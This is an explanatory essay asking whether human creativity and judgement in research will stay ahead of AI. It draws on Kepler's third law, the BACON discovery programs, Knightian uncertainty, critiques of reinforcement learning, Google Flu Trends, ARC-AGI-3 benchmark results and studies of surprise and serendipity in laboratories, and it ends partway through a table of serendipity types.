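# Will human creativity and judgement in research stay ahead of AI?

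## What would it mean for people to stay ahead in research?

Research is the attempt to find out something nobody yet knows and to establish it well enough that others can rely on it. For most of its history, people did all the thinking and used machines to measure and calculate. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the thinking too. Many scientists and writers still expect people to keep an advantage, usually because people seem better at coping with open-ended uncertainty, noticing the unexpected and judging what is worth pursuing. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which part of research they mean and what "ahead" means.

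### One discovery, stage by stage

Research involves choosing a question, forming a hypothesis (a proposed answer definite enough to be wrong), designing a test, carrying it out and judging the result. Johannes Kepler's third law of planetary motion is a good example, partly because he recorded when the idea came to him. This account follows the philosopher of science Albrecht Heeffer in *Models of Scientific Discovery*.

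Kepler wanted to know how the time a planet takes to circle the Sun depends on its distance from the Sun. He thought the question had a neat answer because he believed God had laid out the universe by geometry, and he spent years trying to match the planets to musical intervals and nested solids. He eventually hypothesized that the square of the period is proportional to the cube of the distance. He could test this rule against the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations. If the Earth's distance and year both count as 1, Mars, at a distance of 1.524, should take the square root of 1.524³, or about 1.88 years, which matches its actual period.

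Kepler's first attempt to carry out the test failed. He had the idea on 8 March 1618, but he miscalculated and rejected the law as false. When he came back to it on 15 May, the law agreed so closely with seventeen years of work on Brahe's data that he suspected he had assumed the answer at the outset. He was by then judging the result, the last stage, which continued long after him. Isaac Newton later derived a more general law from gravitation, under which Kepler's law is only approximately true.

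An AI system could be strong at some of these stages and weak at others. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Ross King (2026) argues that machines can already do each part of science and that the remaining difficulty is combining the parts. King is an enthusiast whose group built Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and ran its own experiments to test them. Even so, King thinks people are better at handling the physical world, at being flexible, and at the first stage of research, where they must tell important questions from merely tractable ones.

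### New, surprising and valuable

The advantage people are supposed to keep is usually called creativity. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defines it as the ability to come up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable. An idea can be new to the person who has it without being new to history, as when a child works out something that has been in textbooks for a century. Researchers prize ideas that are new to history, but the thinking behind both kinds may be much the same.

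Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes three ways in which such ideas arise. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity stays within an accepted style of thinking and finds what its rules already allowed. Boden's example, in the Institute of Art and Ideas' *AI Artificial Imagination*, is a new molecule within a known area of chemistry. Transformational creativity changes the rules. As long as chemists took organic molecules to be open strings of carbon atoms, benzene could not be a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé gave up that constraint, proposed the ring, and opened a whole field of chemistry. (The line between exploring and transforming is blurred, as Boden admits, since any small change of rule makes something possible that was not possible before.)

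Boden does not assign the first two kinds to machines and reserve the third for people. Great scientists spend most of their time exploring, and a program can easily transform its own rules by altering them at random. Judging which of the results are good is much harder. In 2009 Boden thought combination was the hardest kind for computers, because a machine can pair ideas endlessly but needs a store of general knowledge to pick out the apt pairs, and no AI system then had one. Systems that have since learned from enormous quantities of writing have much more of that knowledge, but it is less clear that they can judge which new ideas are valuable.

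IBM's Chef Watson, a recipe-writing program from 2013, shows that a machine needs data on value before it can estimate it. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes how the program measured a dish's novelty by how much the dish changed its statistical picture of recipes (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the picture after and the picture before). It estimated value from data on flavour compounds and people's ratings of how pleasant things taste. Expert chefs judged many of the results both new and good. Nobody has comparable data for estimating the value of scientific hypotheses.

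### Language models and agents

Most of the AI systems discussed here are large language models. To build one, developers start with a vast body of text and a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The training software compares these probabilities with what actually came next and adjusts the numbers so that the right continuation would have been slightly more probable. After a huge number of these adjustments, the network can continue almost any text plausibly, which requires it to have learned grammar, a great many facts and something of how arguments work.

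A plausible continuation of a text may still be false or useless. Developers therefore train the model further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and each attempt gets a score. The score may come from a person, a second model that imitates people's ratings, or an automatic check, such as running code to see if it works. Training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. Because the score depends on results and not on resemblance to existing text, reinforcement learning can in principle take a model beyond the text it was trained on.

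An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps. A surrounding program gives the model a goal and a list of available tools, such as a literature search or a calculator. The model writes a request, the program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model uses the longer text to choose its next step. King describes such a system as able to split a goal into smaller tasks, look for errors in intermediate results and change its plan. Developers can also run many agents together, with some proposing ideas and others criticising them. An agent with only software tools is limited to computation, but one with access to laboratory robots can run physical experiments.

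### Problems with and without a test

Reinforcement learning needs a score, and some problems are much easier to score than others. A problem is verifiable if someone can check a proposed answer quickly and reliably. Formal proof is the clearest case, because a computer can check every line of a proof, however hard it was to find. An open-ended problem has no agreed test of success and no fixed list of possible answers. For example, there is no way to score an answer to the question of what a laboratory studying ageing should work on for the next ten years.

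In a 1957 talk published as *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958), two founders of AI research, drew a related distinction. They called a problem well-structured if it could be stated in numbers and solved by known, practicable methods. Drafting a sick-leave policy or judging a school system was ill-structured. This differs slightly from the distinction between verifiable and unverifiable problems. Finding a difficult proof is ill-structured by their standard, since no known method is sure to find it in reasonable time, yet the proof can be verified. Simon and Newell, whose own program searched for proofs, remarked that checking one would take only a simple algorithm. So when a machine solves a hard verifiable problem, it finds something that nobody knew how to find, although someone could say in advance what would count as a solution.

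Much of science mixes the two. A chemist can measure within days whether a compound binds to a protein, but learning whether it helps patients may take years, and no test can show whether this was the right disease to work on. Sometimes people start without a defined problem. The MIT Press Reader's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* describes how some artists treated their task as a problem to solve, while others spent much of their time working out what the problem was. Later researchers found that many of the most meaningful inventions depend on working out what the problem is. The extreme case is what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can attach well-founded probabilities to the outcomes.

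### Four meanings of "ahead"

Most attention goes to comparing the best person with the best AI. Judging that comparison requires knowing which frontier problems each has solved that the other could not, and who supplied the decisive idea when they worked together. Average test scores are of little help. Mackenzie (2025), in *Can AI Truly Match Human Creativity?*, describes a 2024 study that compared language models with 100,000 human results on a task of naming words as unrelated in meaning as possible. Some models, including GPT-4, beat the human average, but the most creative people still beat the models. Naming unrelated words is very different from doing science, and those models are now old, but the study shows that whether people are ahead can depend on which people are compared.

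A second comparison, between AI and the typical scientist, matters to someone deciding whether to hire a researcher or pay for computing time. The evidence for it comes from blind evaluations of the everyday ideas, analyses and reviews that working researchers and AI systems produce, along with the time and cost of each. AI could far outperform the typical scientist even if a few hundred exceptional scientists stayed ahead of it.

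Staying ahead could also mean that the scientific community as a whole does better research than a large number of AI agents. Agents running on one model may share its blind spots, whereas people with different training can catch each other's mistakes. Comparing the two groups would require knowing how varied each group's ideas are, how quickly errors come to light, and how much the group improves on its members. In *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery* (1990), the philosopher Stephen Downes complained that computer models of discovery left out the social character of science. Hans Krebs discovered the ornithine cycle, a chain of reactions in the body, with an assistant named Henseleit, who for long stretches did all the experiments, but the program meant to reproduce the discovery modelled a single mind. Downes conceded that a program could in principle model two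 investigators who combine their results, so the social character of science does not by itself favour people.

On the last reading, people are ahead if they set the aims. No test of ability can settle this, because it is a matter of authority. A hospital board can direct surgeons who are far better at surgery than anyone on the board. Whether people set the aims of research depends on who controls the money and the laboratories, and whether they understand the work well enough to steer it. Who ought to decide is a further, moral question. King's list of human strengths doesn't separate authority from skill. It includes both recognising an important question, which is an ability that a machine might come to match, and moral responsibility, which is a position that people hold.

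### Lovelace, Turing and a program called BACON

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do (text available at Classics in the History of Psychology). She meant this as a caution against exaggerated hopes, and in the same passage she expected that recasting mathematics for the engine would give people new insight into mathematics.

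Alan Turing (1950) replied that machines surprised him all the time. He argued that people wrongly assume anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once, and so they overlook the merit in working those consequences out. This is a good defence of what Boden later called exploration, but a weaker answer to Lovelace. The University of Birmingham's *What Got Lost in Translation* makes the natural objection that surprising someone is different from originating something. A person may be surprised only because they were careless. Turing gave a better reply later in the same paper, where he proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it. Such a machine would do things nobody had specifically ordered it to do, and today's language models are closer to that proposal than to Babbage's engine.

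Simon and Newell were much bolder, predicting in the 1957 lecture that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) points out that the chess prediction took until 1997 to come true, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The theorem took about as long if "important" is read generously. In 1996 the program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open for decades. The AI proofs of 2026 meet the description however strictly "important" is read.

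Simon went on to work on empirical science. With Pat Langley and others he developed BACON, a series of programs from the late 1970s and 1980s that looked for laws in tables of numbers. Langley, in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, listed Kepler's third law, Ohm's law and the ideal gas law among its rediscoveries. The method is simple enough to follow by hand. If two quantities rise together, the program considers their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it considers their product. It stops when some combination stays constant. The first version received three invented planets, with distances D and periods P:

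| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so the program tries D/P. That falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D and gets D²/P, which rises. It then multiplies D/P by D²/P and gets D³/P², which is constant, as Kepler's third law states.

Heeffer thinks BACON's result was built in rather than discovered. The programmers admitted to choosing the figures to fit the law exactly, and other formulas fit them as well, such as P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 6/10. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because some such curve will pass through almost any three points, and for the real planet Mercury, at a distance of 0.387, this one gives a year of less than zero. Heeffer has a more damaging complaint about a later version of BACON, which worked with figures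 for six real planets. In place of the periods, that version was given a quantity the programmers had prepared, which appears nowhere in Kepler's tables. *High-level perception, representation, and analogy* (Chalmers, French and Hofstadter, 1992) makes the more general point that programs like BACON start from representations that people have coded by hand, and so skip the work of making sense of a confused situation.

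In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), an experiment from Simon's side of the debate, fourteen people received the planetary figures without being told what they were. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came close, so people can also do the search that BACON performed, though most of them failed to complete it. But these people, like the program, started with two clean columns of numbers and the knowledge that there was a law to find. Kepler had to choose distance and period from everything he knew about the heavens. Heeffer does not conclude that this is beyond computers, and has modelled Kepler's earlier work on refraction as a program that generates and tests geometrical hypotheses. However, the program starts from Kepler's own assumption that some ratio between lines in his diagram stays constant.

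## Why might people cope better when the possibilities are unknown?

At the frontier of research, nobody has a complete list of what might be true. Before Kekulé proposed the benzene ring, a chemist could have ranked every open chain of six carbon atoms by plausibility, and the right structure would not have been among them. One argument for a lasting human advantage is that developers train AI systems to choose well among possibilities that somebody has already represented, whereas people have always had to act in situations that nobody foresaw.

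### Risk, uncertainty and the wheel

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight argued that measurable and unmeasurable uncertainties are so different that they should not share a name. He called the measurable kind "risk". A fire insurer, for example, doesn't know which houses will burn this year, but can estimate from past records roughly how many will, which is enough to set a premium. Knight kept the word "uncertainty" for cases nobody can measure, such as founding a company to sell a kind of product that has never existed, where there are no such records.

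Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, quote an example from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Before anyone invented the wheel, nobody could discuss the probability of its invention, because describing it well enough to bet on would have meant inventing it. Once it was invented, there was no uncertainty left. Many of the discoveries scientists prize most are like this, including quantum mechanics, whose discovery no physicist in 1850 could have estimated the probability of.

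In *Psychological AI*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2023) uses a related distinction, from the statistician Leonard Savage, between small and large worlds. In a small world, people know every state the world could be in and every consequence that could follow, as they do with a lottery. If they also know the probabilities, they face risk in Knight's sense. In a large world, some of the states or consequences are unknown, perhaps because the world keeps changing in unexpected ways. Savage helped found the modern theory of rational choice, in which a person gives each state a probability and picks the action with the best average result. But he thought it ridiculous to apply the theory to planning a picnic or playing chess.

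Those two examples are difficult for different reasons. Things can happen at a picnic that nobody thought of, while the rules of chess fix everything that can happen but allow far too many lines of play to examine them all. Computers have handled the difficulty of chess well enough to beat every human player, so the case that people cope better has to rest on possibilities nobody has thought of.

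### A cause that is not on the list

Suppose a biologist's cell cultures keep dying. She thinks of three possible causes and gives them probabilities: a contaminated growth medium (0.5), a faulty incubator (0.3) and a weak batch of cells (0.2). The true cause, which she hasn't thought of, is a new floor cleaner whose fumes reach the cultures on Tuesday evenings. Then she notices that all of this week's deaths happened on Tuesday night.

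Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise probabilities in the light of evidence. She multiplies each cause's probability by the chance of seeing this evidence if that cause were the true one, and then divides each product by their total, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the Tuesday pattern would be unlikely under all three of her causes:

| Cause | Probability before | Chance of the evidence | Product | Probability after |
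|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated medium | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.42 |
| Faulty incubator | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.50 |
| Weak cells | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.08 |
| Cleaning fumes (not on her list) | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

None of the three causes explains the evidence well, but Bayes' rule still divides all of her confidence among them. If the same thing happens for ten weeks, the probability she assigns to the incubator rises above 0.998, even though the incubator isn't the cause. The probability of the fumes stays at zero, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. A careful statistician would notice that the evidence was improbable under every listed cause and suspect that the list was incomplete, but Bayes' rule cannot supply the missing cause.

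The usual fix is to reserve some probability for "something else". Suppose she gives it 0.1 and scales the other three down to 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. To update, she needs the probability of a Tuesday pattern if the cause is something else, but she can't work that out for an unspecified cause. If she guesses 0.5, the probability of "something else" rises to 0.82. If she guesses 0.01, it falls to 0.08. She has no good reason to prefer either guess. Even at 0.82, she would know only that the cause is probably missing from her list. She would still have to think of asking what the cleaners do on Tuesdays.

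The catch-all is still useful as a warning, but somebody has to think of the fumes, and people are supposed to be especially good at that. Smith (2016) made an early version of this argument in *Idealizations of Uncertainty, and Lessons from Artificial Intelligence*. Smith argued that AI systems rely on listing every future possibility, which makes them brittle when nobody can, while human decision-making has proved fairly robust despite its faults. That reasonably described the AI of the time, which was best known for searching through positions in games.

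### Training for a world that stays the same

Lehman and colleagues, who work on AI themselves, give the most detailed version of the argument. Their main target is reinforcement learning, and in particular the mathematics in which researchers usually state its problems, the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, which is just a number, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training searches for the policy that gives the highest average value of the return, G:

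G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward after the first step, R₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps after the first counts for about 37% of its full value, and one 1,000 steps after the first counts for about 0.004%.

This setup contains several assumptions that suit a board game better than a laboratory. The most important is that the agent will later work in the same unchanging environment it trained in. This closed-world assumption means that everything that can happen is already represented in the training setting. Discounting also makes the agent indifferent even to catastrophe if it is far enough in the future. Training usually consists of separate episodes that cannot affect one another. A robot might finish each task slightly faster by straining its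 motors, which does almost no harm within one episode but ruins the robot over its working life.

Another problem is that averages leave out how much results vary. Two taxis may both take 40 minutes on average, but if one varies by 5 minutes and the other by 20, a passenger with a plane to catch would not treat them alike. The mathematics also describes a single agent, while companies deploy thousands of copies. If one self-driving car cannot handle a rare kind of weather, every copy may fail on the same day.

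Researchers know these assumptions are false and have relaxed many of them. They add random disturbances to the training environment, or train an agent on a family of tasks so that it learns how to learn. Lehman and colleagues reply that the experimenter still has to decide in advance what will vary and by how much, so the agent is prepared only for the kinds of surprises the experimenter thought of.

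Lehman and colleagues use mushrooms to illustrate how a neural network can fail when it generalizes to unfamiliar cases. Suppose an agent has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of their caps, and it meets a new species whose measurements resemble those of edible ones. A network that extends the pattern will classify the mushroom as food, whereas a sensible forager will leave it alone because it is unfamiliar and a mistake could be fatal. However, the example gives only limited support to the idea that people cope better with the unknown. Caution about unfamiliar mushrooms is a rule that people can state and a machine can follow, and it works without anyone foreseeing the particular mushroom. The same is true of carrying spare fuel in an aeroplane, another of their examples.

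Lehman and colleagues call the usual approach to training "anticipate-and-train". Developers collect as many problems as they can, add others they imagine might arise, train a single policy until it stops improving, and release it into a changing world. They call evolution's approach "diversify-and-filter". Living things keep varying, each lineage is in effect a bet on how to survive, and conditions that nobody predicted eliminate the bad bets. For example, zebra mussels reached the Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s. They spread quickly and clogged water pipes, even though their ancestors had never lived there. Lehman and colleagues think science works in much the same way, with researchers in many fields producing rival hypotheses and experiments weeding out the wrong ones.

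Lehman and colleagues accept that language models are very useful in situations their developers never planned for, which seems to count against the argument. They attribute this to the enormous range of text the models learn from, which leaves few everyday situations unlike anything in the training data. Original research is a harder case. When developers score a model's answers with a second model that imitates people's ratings, an original answer may be unlike anything the second model has learned to rate. Training could then discourage the originality it was supposed to reward. Lehman and colleagues suggest testing whether such scoring models recognize answers that are strange but demonstrably correct. This problem doesn't arise where a proof checker gives the score, because a checker accepts an unusual proof as readily as a familiar one. It is a serious worry for open-ended problems,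 where a learned imitation of human taste may be the only score available.

### One week of data against 50 million searches

Gigerenzer bases his case on forecasts rather than on the mathematics of training. He argues that complex algorithms work best in stable, well-defined situations with plenty of data, and that human intelligence evolved to handle situations that lack these features. In his view, people cope by using heuristics, simple rules that by design leave out most of the available information.

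His main example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated how many visits to American doctors were due to flu. Google's engineers analysed 50 million search terms, tested 450 million candidate models, and chose one with 45 variables, which they trained on data from 2003 to 2007. When swine flu struck in the spring of 2009, the estimates were too low for months because the model had learned to expect flu in winter. The engineers then increased the number of variables to about 160, but the new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. After two more revisions, Google closed the service in 2015.

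Gigerenzer compares Google Flu Trends with a simple rule, which predicts that this week's proportion of flu-related visits will equal the most recent week's. Between March 2007 and August 2015, the rule was off by 9% on average and Google Flu Trends by 20%, and the rule was more accurate in every year. It uses only the latest week's figure, so it contained no winter pattern that needed correcting when swine flu arrived.

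The comparison is good evidence that more data and more variables don't always help. It does little to show that people forecast better than machines, because no human forecaster took part and a computer can follow the one-line rule. In a later contest that Gigerenzer describes, none of the more complicated models beat the rule at forecasting one or two weeks ahead, but a neural network was best at three or four weeks.

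Google's search data still had some value. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* tested a model that combined the data with past flu levels and kept revising the relationship between them. Its error was 16.0% to 52.7% lower than that of a model using past flu levels alone, depending on how much history it learned from. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, corrected Google's estimates using flu rates and Google's own output from the previous three weeks. This cut the error by 44% over five seasons, and by 80% in 2012/13, when Google's estimates had been especially poor. Much of the failure therefore came from keeping the model fixed while conditions changed, and the remedy was to keep updating it.

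Knowing when to trust a simple rule is a more human skill, as another of Gigerenzer's examples shows. A parent knows of one accident in the local river and a dozen falls from trees. Yesterday a crocodile in the river ate a neighbour's child. By the tallies, the river is still much safer than the trees, but no sane parent would send a child there. If the neighbour had instead reported that a normally reliable make of car had broken down, the parent would be right to stick with the long-run record. The two cases look the same statistically, but the parent knows that a crocodile stays in the river and that one broken-down car is little evidence about the next. Google Flu Trends had no such knowledge, but language models have a great deal of it, so an argument that was strong against the forecasting systems of 2009 doesn't automatically apply to them.

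### People cannot list the unknown either

Some economists deny that there is anything here to cope with. Lehman and colleagues quote Milton Friedman, who rejected Knight's distinction because he thought we can treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to every conceivable event. He is partly right, since people's choices between bets at different odds will reveal a probability for almost any event they can describe. But his argument covers only conceivable events, and nobody could have been offered a bet on the wheel before someone had conceived of it. Lehman and colleagues ask what basis a caveman would have for estimating the year in which someone would invent the graphics chip.

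I would not want the caveman to carry too much weight, though, because he is a person. 

Neither people nor machines can list possibilities they haven't thought of. If Friedman was right, people have no special advantage under uncertainty, because everything reduces to probabilities and computers are better at those. If he was wrong, people would still need some way of coping that machines lack in order to do better.

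In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram describes another limit that people share. Astronomers can work out where a planet will be in a thousand years without following it through every day in between. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its outcome is to go through all the steps. His favourite examples are rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Some rules of this kind produce patterns so irregular that nobody knows how to predict a distant row without computing all the earlier ones.

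Wolfram concludes that neither AI nor human minds will ever "solve" science, though people sometimes read his conclusion about AI as reassurance. He argues, from an unproven conjecture about computation, that science succeeds only where shortcuts exist, whether people or AI are looking for them. He reserves only the choice of what counts as interesting for people, and that concerns the aims of research more than the ability to do it.

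Wolfram's work also shows that a mechanical search of a closed world can find something nobody had foreseen. In 2000 he had a computer go through possible axioms for logic one at a time. It found a single axiom with six operations, where the simplest system known until then had nine. He writes that he could never have constructed it himself.

Evolution is also a doubtful model for the individual researcher. It copes with the unknown by producing enormous numbers of organisms, most of which fail. Trilobites died out after flourishing for over 200 million years, and some creatures carried across the Atlantic in ballast tanks died on arrival. Science can withstand failed ideas for the same reason, since many people are trying different ones. A single scientist tries only a few, and may keep defending a favourite theory long after the evidence has gone against it.

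This moves the supposed advantage from the individual to the community, whose members are less likely than copies of one model to share a blind spot. The advantage is real for now, but Lehman and colleagues don't think it is permanent. They say nothing prevents machine learning from using diversify-and-filter, and they suggest two ways to start. Developers could train many different solutions to ordinary problems and discard those that fail on unusual ones. They could also train competing language models on texts in the order people wrote them, so that each model repeatedly encounters later texts it has not seen.

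### Games without instructions

Unlike the biologist with her three causes, a language model has no fixed list of hypotheses. It can write anything that someone could put into words, including "the cleaners changed their floor cleaner". *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes this point in reply to Lehman and colleagues. A language model gives some probability to every possible sequence of words, so it can treat unknown unknowns as very rare events, or as part of the "missing mass", the total probability of everything not yet observed.

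Mathematically, this removes the zero from the Bayes table, but on its own it achieves little more than the catch-all did. The probability that a model will write a sentence is not the probability that the sentence is true, and a hypothesis among countless others is no help until something singles it out. To be useful, the model must become much more likely to mention the cleaners after seeing that the deaths fall on Tuesdays, and must then propose a way to check. Lehman and colleagues expected reasoning to help somewhat but not enough, partly because nobody knew how well a model's reasoning would hold up in situations unlike those it had learned from. They pointed to the ARC puzzles, a set of small visual problems that language models had until recently failed to solve, apparently because each puzzle was of a new kind.

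ARC-AGI-3, a later test in that series, comes much closer to the question. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 as a collection of small computer games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a set of permitted actions. Nobody explains what the shapes are, what the actions do or what counts as winning. The player has to try things, guess the rules, and revise the guesses when the game does something unexpected.

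The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are new to the game. The foundation first used the second-best human result on each level as the standard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this rewarded luck, so the standard is now the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, drawn from about 500 members of the public. People can solve all of the games, but an average person would not score 100%. That score requires finishing every level at least as efficiently as the typical person who completed it, and many people would fall short on at least one level.

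The best score the foundation had verified for an AI system was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July. Part of the difficulty was memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's score tripled once the surrounding program let it keep its earlier reasoning from move to move and condense long histories. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with that kind of memory and 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own visible notes. In a run with the fuller memory, it beat the human standard on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average.

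Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the most recent scores, from the results the foundation released on 4 December:

| Player | With earlier reasoning kept | With visible notes only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | no score given | 81.2% |
| Human standard | 100% | 100% |

The first column seems the fairer comparison with people, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. The foundation uses the notes-only version to compare companies on equal terms, and thinks a truly general AI should be able to manage with it. If the first column is the fairer comparison, the best AI systems now discover unstated rules at least as efficiently as typical members of the public.

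How they do it bears directly on the argument about lists. In one maze game, GPT-6 Astra, using coding tools, began with a program for finding its way around. It added rules for combat, then a model of how the guards patrolled, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. It extended its set of hypotheses as it found reason to during the game. This doesn't require one of the largest models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents built on a freely available model that ran on a single graphics card without internet access. Each agent tried a few actions at a time and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the hypotheses it had ruled out. The agents scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, with no training on the test games.

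These results are strong evidence against the claim that AI can only choose from possibilities somebody has listed for it. They are weaker evidence about Knightian uncertainty. The foundation points out that the games are deterministic and closed-ended: the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every game has a goal. The player doesn't know the rules, but the designer does. The results also compare AI with the general public, not with people who investigate unfamiliar things for a living. The foundation plans a successor, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

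A player of ARC-AGI-3 knows there is something to find, but the biologist whose cultures die on Tuesdays has to decide whether the pattern is worth her time before looking for a cause. The first few deaths might be a coincidence, and she grew the cells for a different experiment.

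## Does discovery depend on disorder and accident?

The Tuesday cell deaths happened because the laboratory let fumes from the floor cleaner reach the cultures. A better-run laboratory would have kept the fumes out, and nobody would have learned that the cleaner kills cells. Some people think much of science advances through accidents like this, and worry that AI will make research too orderly for them to happen.

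Julio Ottino and Brian Uzzi, professors at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, made a similar argument in *Science* in 2026. They criticized "end-to-end science", in which AI handles every step from the hypothesis to the published paper. In a passage quoted in Kellogg Insight's *AI’s perfection problem* (2026), they describe "redundant efforts, failed attempts, and divergent paths" as sources of discovery rather than waste to eliminate. They argue that pressure to optimize makes researchers converge, trying things faster but within a smaller space, so that they may produce more results while exploring less of the unexpected.

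For example, a chemist who wants a higher yield changes the temperature slightly, keeps the change if the yield improves, and repeats. Eventually every small change lowers the yield, and she stops. A different solvent might have doubled the yield, but only after a few poor results while she learned to use it. Because she keeps only changes that improve the yield, she would have abandoned the solvent after the first poor result. A rival who was oddly fond of the solvent might have kept using it long enough to get the higher yield.

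The argument applies to any research run this way, with or without AI. A program can spend a tenth of its effort on options that look unpromising, and reinforcement learning programs routinely do something similar. Ottino and Uzzi's warning also applies only if an engineered process replaces an evolutionary one. Whether that happens depends on how institutions use AI, and the early evidence is mixed. Kellogg Insight describes research by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein on AlphaFold2, an AI model from 2020 that predicts a protein's structure in minutes. The research found that biologists kept their older methods and went on to study a broader range of proteins. However, *AI won’t fix a broken system* (Requarth, 2026) cites an analysis of 41 million papers that linked AI use to a nearly 5% narrower range of topics.

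### What laboratories do with surprises

*How scientists think* describes a year the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university, studying how often research goes off plan. He concentrated on recording their weekly meetings because he found that scientists often could not remember afterwards how an idea had developed. That is a good reason to prefer his recordings to scientists' own accounts of their discoveries.

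Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, analysed twelve meetings from three of the laboratories, with Dunbar as one of the authors. They counted what happened to each result:

| What happened | Number of results |
|---|---|
| Scientists reported a result | 417 |
| The result contradicted their prediction | 223 |
| They first blamed the method | 196 |
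| They followed the surprise up | 154 |
| The surprise occurred again | 84 |
| They now explained it by theory, not method | 51 |

More than half of the results were surprises, and the scientists nearly always suspected a mistake first, such as the wrong incubation temperature. They initially offered a theoretical explanation for only 12% of the surprises, but did so for 61% of those that recurred.

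The scientists knew how often experiments go wrong, so they had a reason for doing this, even if it may look like stubbornness. Applying Bayes' rule leads to a similar approach. Suppose one surprise in eight is a real effect, and that real effects recur nine times in ten but mistakes only one time in ten. When a surprise recurs, the probability that it is real rises from 12.5% to about 56%.

These figures support part of Ottino and Uzzi's case. The laboratories separated discoveries from blunders by repeating experiments that had already given an answer, which can look redundant. The figures give less support to the idea that science needs chaos. Most surprises never led to a new theory, and those that did had first gone through fairly strict screening. Dunbar told Times Higher Education that there was some truth in the idea of accidental discovery but also "a large myth surrounding it".

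Much of the filtering was social. At four meetings of one laboratory, Dunbar counted 22 expected results and 18 unexpected ones (another 30 came from exploratory experiments, where nobody had made a prediction). The expected results prompted 23 exchanges with other people in the room, and the unexpected ones prompted 176. Twelve of the 18 unexpected results led to new hypotheses. Early in a project, though, the scientists ignored surprises that affected only a minor assumption. The laboratories studied were all leading ones, so less successful laboratories may handle surprises in the same way.

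### Four kinds of lucky discovery

Most surprises at a laboratory meeting are small. Serendipity usually means something grander, an unexpected discovery that proves valuable, and Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, sorted more than a hundred reported cases of it. His starting point was the archive of the sociologist Robert Merton, who had collected such stories for decades. Yaqub asked whether the researchers had a particular problem in mind, and whether they solved that problem or a different one. The answers give four types, each named after someone who wrote about it:

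| Type | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | They sought one thing and found another | Investigators of a mustard gas explosion in 1943 saw that soldiers' white blood cell counts were falling, which suggested a treatment for cancers of those cells |
| Mertonian | They found what they sought by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear had spent a decade trying to make rubber withstand heat when he let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
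| Bushian | They had no particular problem in mind but solved an existing one | A patient taking a new antihistamine for hives in 1947 mentioned no longer feeling sick on the ride to the doctor |
| Stephanian | They found an answer before anyone had the problem | In 1903 a chemist named Benedictus dropped a flask whose pieces held together, and he later realized that cars needed such glass |

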